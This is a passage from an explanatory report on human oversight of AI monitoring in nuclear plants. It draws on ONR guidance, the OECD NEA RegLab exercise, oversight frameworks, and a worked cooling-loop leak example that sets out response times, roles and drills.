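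ONR found no fundamental conflict between these uses and existing UK rules, although this isn't a formal regulatory position. ONR suggests strict controls at first, which companies could relax as they learn how reliable the AI is. That is sensible for waste sorting, where staff could find errors every week, but it might take decades to collect enough real cases to judge a leak monitor's reliability.

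The document also summarises research for ONR that found no suitable way to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have serious consequences, but concluded that many uses are still possible if companies combine AI with conventional technology. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, a research report for ONR, adds that several of the unsolved problems affect the whole AI industry because the technology is still fairly immature.

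### The RegLab exercise

The regulatory exercise closest to the cooling-loop example is RegLab, run by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its first cycle ran from August to October 2025. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants invented an AI monitor that looked for anomalies in live plant data, wrote a mock safety case for it, and examined the case in two workshops. About 30 regulators, plant licensees, vendors and technologists attended the Toronto workshop, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. The NEA planned further cycles on operational support, safety cases and cyber security for 2026 and 2027 (OECD NEA, 2025).

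The OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the project's conclusions, published in 2026. Participants agreed that explanations help justify an AI system but aren't enough where a failure could seriously affect safety. They still considered layers of independent protection essential. They also wanted AI systems to give reasons that auditors could check and quantify, and training data that represented the plant's real conditions.

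An explanation may also rest on the same false readings as the diagnosis it supports. Nuclear News reports that participants considered using fixed rules or a physics model to check the AI's output, or using the AI as a second opinion on a conventional method. On the cooling loop, a simple calculation of water entering and leaving could test the leak diagnosis, provided it used sensors the diagnosis did not rely on.

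Participants also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, and insisted that this would require diverse and redundant barriers. Running closer to the limits would also leave the crew less time to respond. If the cooling loop ran 0.2 bar closer to its shutdown limit and the pressure fell by 0.05 bar a minute, the crew would lose four minutes.

RegLab reports what a small group of informed people agreed on, without testing a real monitor or crew. Their agreement is some evidence because regulators and vendors have different interests. It is also consistent with the earlier experiments in which fuller explanations did more to make people accept good advice than to help them reject bad advice. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) also offers expert opinion, and states that its recommendations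 are not a consensus of the agency's member states.

### Who should have the final say

Bye argues that people must remain in the control loop because some of the designers' assumptions will be wrong and unforeseen events will keep happening. He cites the 737 MAX accidents as a warning against designs that fail to account for people. A person may also notice that a situation makes no sense, as Petrov did when the satellites reported only five missiles.

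Another argument for human oversight is that somebody has to answer for a decision that could kill people, and software can't lose an operating licence or explain itself in court. In Britain, according to ONR, a nuclear company may pass some governance work to its suppliers but remains legally accountable.

One objection to requiring human oversight is that a person without enough time or knowledge only takes the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent, while everyone else believes a human is in control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. Bye asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight, and whether operators could still intervene after years of only watching.

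This reply is convincing when time is very short, but it doesn't remove the need for accountability. A company is already responsible for its automatic protection system, even though nobody approves each shutdown. The people who chose the shutdown limits and tested the equipment had months to think, so it is fairer to hold them responsible than an operator who had 20 seconds. Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis also favours automatic action when a person may not respond in time.

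The argument from unforeseen events is stronger, but it depends on people having time and an independent indication. The crew at Three Mile Island had nearly two hours to respond to an accident their training hadn't prepared them for, and still made it worse. It is also easier to justify giving people final authority over overrides that move the plant towards a safe state, such as a shutdown, than over those that move it away from one, such as cancelling emergency cooling.

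### Two minutes and thirty minutes

Faas and colleagues summarise a test for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and others. A person passes only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce the risk, self-control (which exhaustion or alcohol would impair), and fitting intentions, meaning the motivation to do the job properly.

For example, suppose a leak in the cooling loop will cause harm two minutes after the monitor's warning. The operator needs 15 seconds to notice the warning, 20 to read it, 20 to compare the two gauges, 15 to decide and 5 to press the shutdown button. The plant takes another 30 seconds to respond. The total is 105 seconds, which leaves a time margin of 15 seconds, and one more alarm could use that up. These times are invented, but the students in the first life-support experiment took 21 to 28 seconds just to accept a diagnosis.

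If the leak will cause harm after 30 minutes instead, the crew could spend ten minutes getting a reading from the dial gauge, five discussing it and five on an orderly shutdown, and still have ten minutes to spare.

| Condition | Two-minute emergency | Thirty-minute emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Enough to press a shutdown button, but not to find and close a valve outside | Enough to shut down and isolate the leak by hand |
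| Knowledge | Enough to follow a prepared rule, but not to test the diagnosis | Enough to test it, if the independent gauge works |
| Self-control | Surprise may cost more than the 15-second margin | Tired or overloaded operators can hand over to a colleague |
| Fitting intentions | Operators must already know that managers will support a shutdown | Managers have time to press the crew to keep running |

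In the two-minute case, the operator can carry out a decision made earlier but can't effectively oversee the AI's diagnosis, even with a button labelled "override". In the thirty-minute case, the crew has enough time to meet all four conditions, but might not.

Gaube and colleagues make the knowledge condition more precise by asking whether the information is available, whether people detect it, and whether they interpret it correctly. At Three Mile Island, the shift supervisor knew about the high temperature in the drain pipe but misinterpreted it. Another gauge might not have helped him, but a colleague who didn't already have his explanation in mind might have.

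The framework also includes oversight outside the control room. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs. Other overseers look for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. When an emergency lasts only two minutes, most of the useful oversight has to come from these last two groups before the leak begins.

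The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several fields, who then applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other. A control room with both a shift supervisor and an AI specialist could have the same problem. But none of the four cases involved a hazardous plant, and the researchers didn't measure whether the framework reduced harm, the criterion Gaube and colleagues use to define effective oversight.

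### Roles, criteria and drills

The rules and the framework leave each plant to decide who does what. For the cooling loop, the arrangements might look like this if a missed leak would be far worse than a needless shutdown:

| | Two-minute emergency | Thirty-minute emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The automatic protection system. The panel operator may also shut down without asking anyone | The shift supervisor decides, but the panel operator may still shut down alone |
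| Who checks | Nobody outside the control room | A field operator reads the dial gauge, and a colleague assesses the readings before seeing the AI's diagnosis |
| When to shut down | At once, if the monitor reports a leak or either gauge is falling fast | If the dial gauge confirms the fall, or nobody has read it within ten minutes |
| When to dismiss a leak warning | Never during the emergency | Only if the dial gauge is normal and the field operator finds no water |
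| Manual shutdown | One button, wired separately from the AI | The same button, plus valves that people can close by hand |
| Drills | Unannounced and timed, with the monitor sometimes silent | The monitor blames the gauge for a real leak, and a manager telephones to ask for more time |

The ten-minute deadline leaves time for discussion, an orderly shutdown and a delay. Without it, a crew waiting for a better reading could use up all the available time. With or without the deadline, nobody should cancel emergency cooling until the plant meets written conditions like those at the Westinghouse reactors, even if the AI monitor reports that the leak has stopped.

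The formaldehyde experiment and the 737 MAX accidents suggest two further precautions: the shutdown button should look different from every other control, and crews should practise closing the valves by hand.

Six crews each doing five timed drills a year would give the plant 30 results, just enough for the 29 successes in a row. If the crews often took longer than two minutes, the plant would have good reason to stop relying on them to handle that leak. It could then make the shutdown automatic, or change the process so that a leak took longer to cause harm.

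An engineer should also review every warning that operators acted on or dismissed, since the dismissed ones may include real leaks. That engineer needs the authority to disconnect the monitor if its false alarms increase, and a compliance officer should check that the reviews and drills take place. Because neither has to respond to a warning within two minutes, they have time to assess whether the crew could do so.
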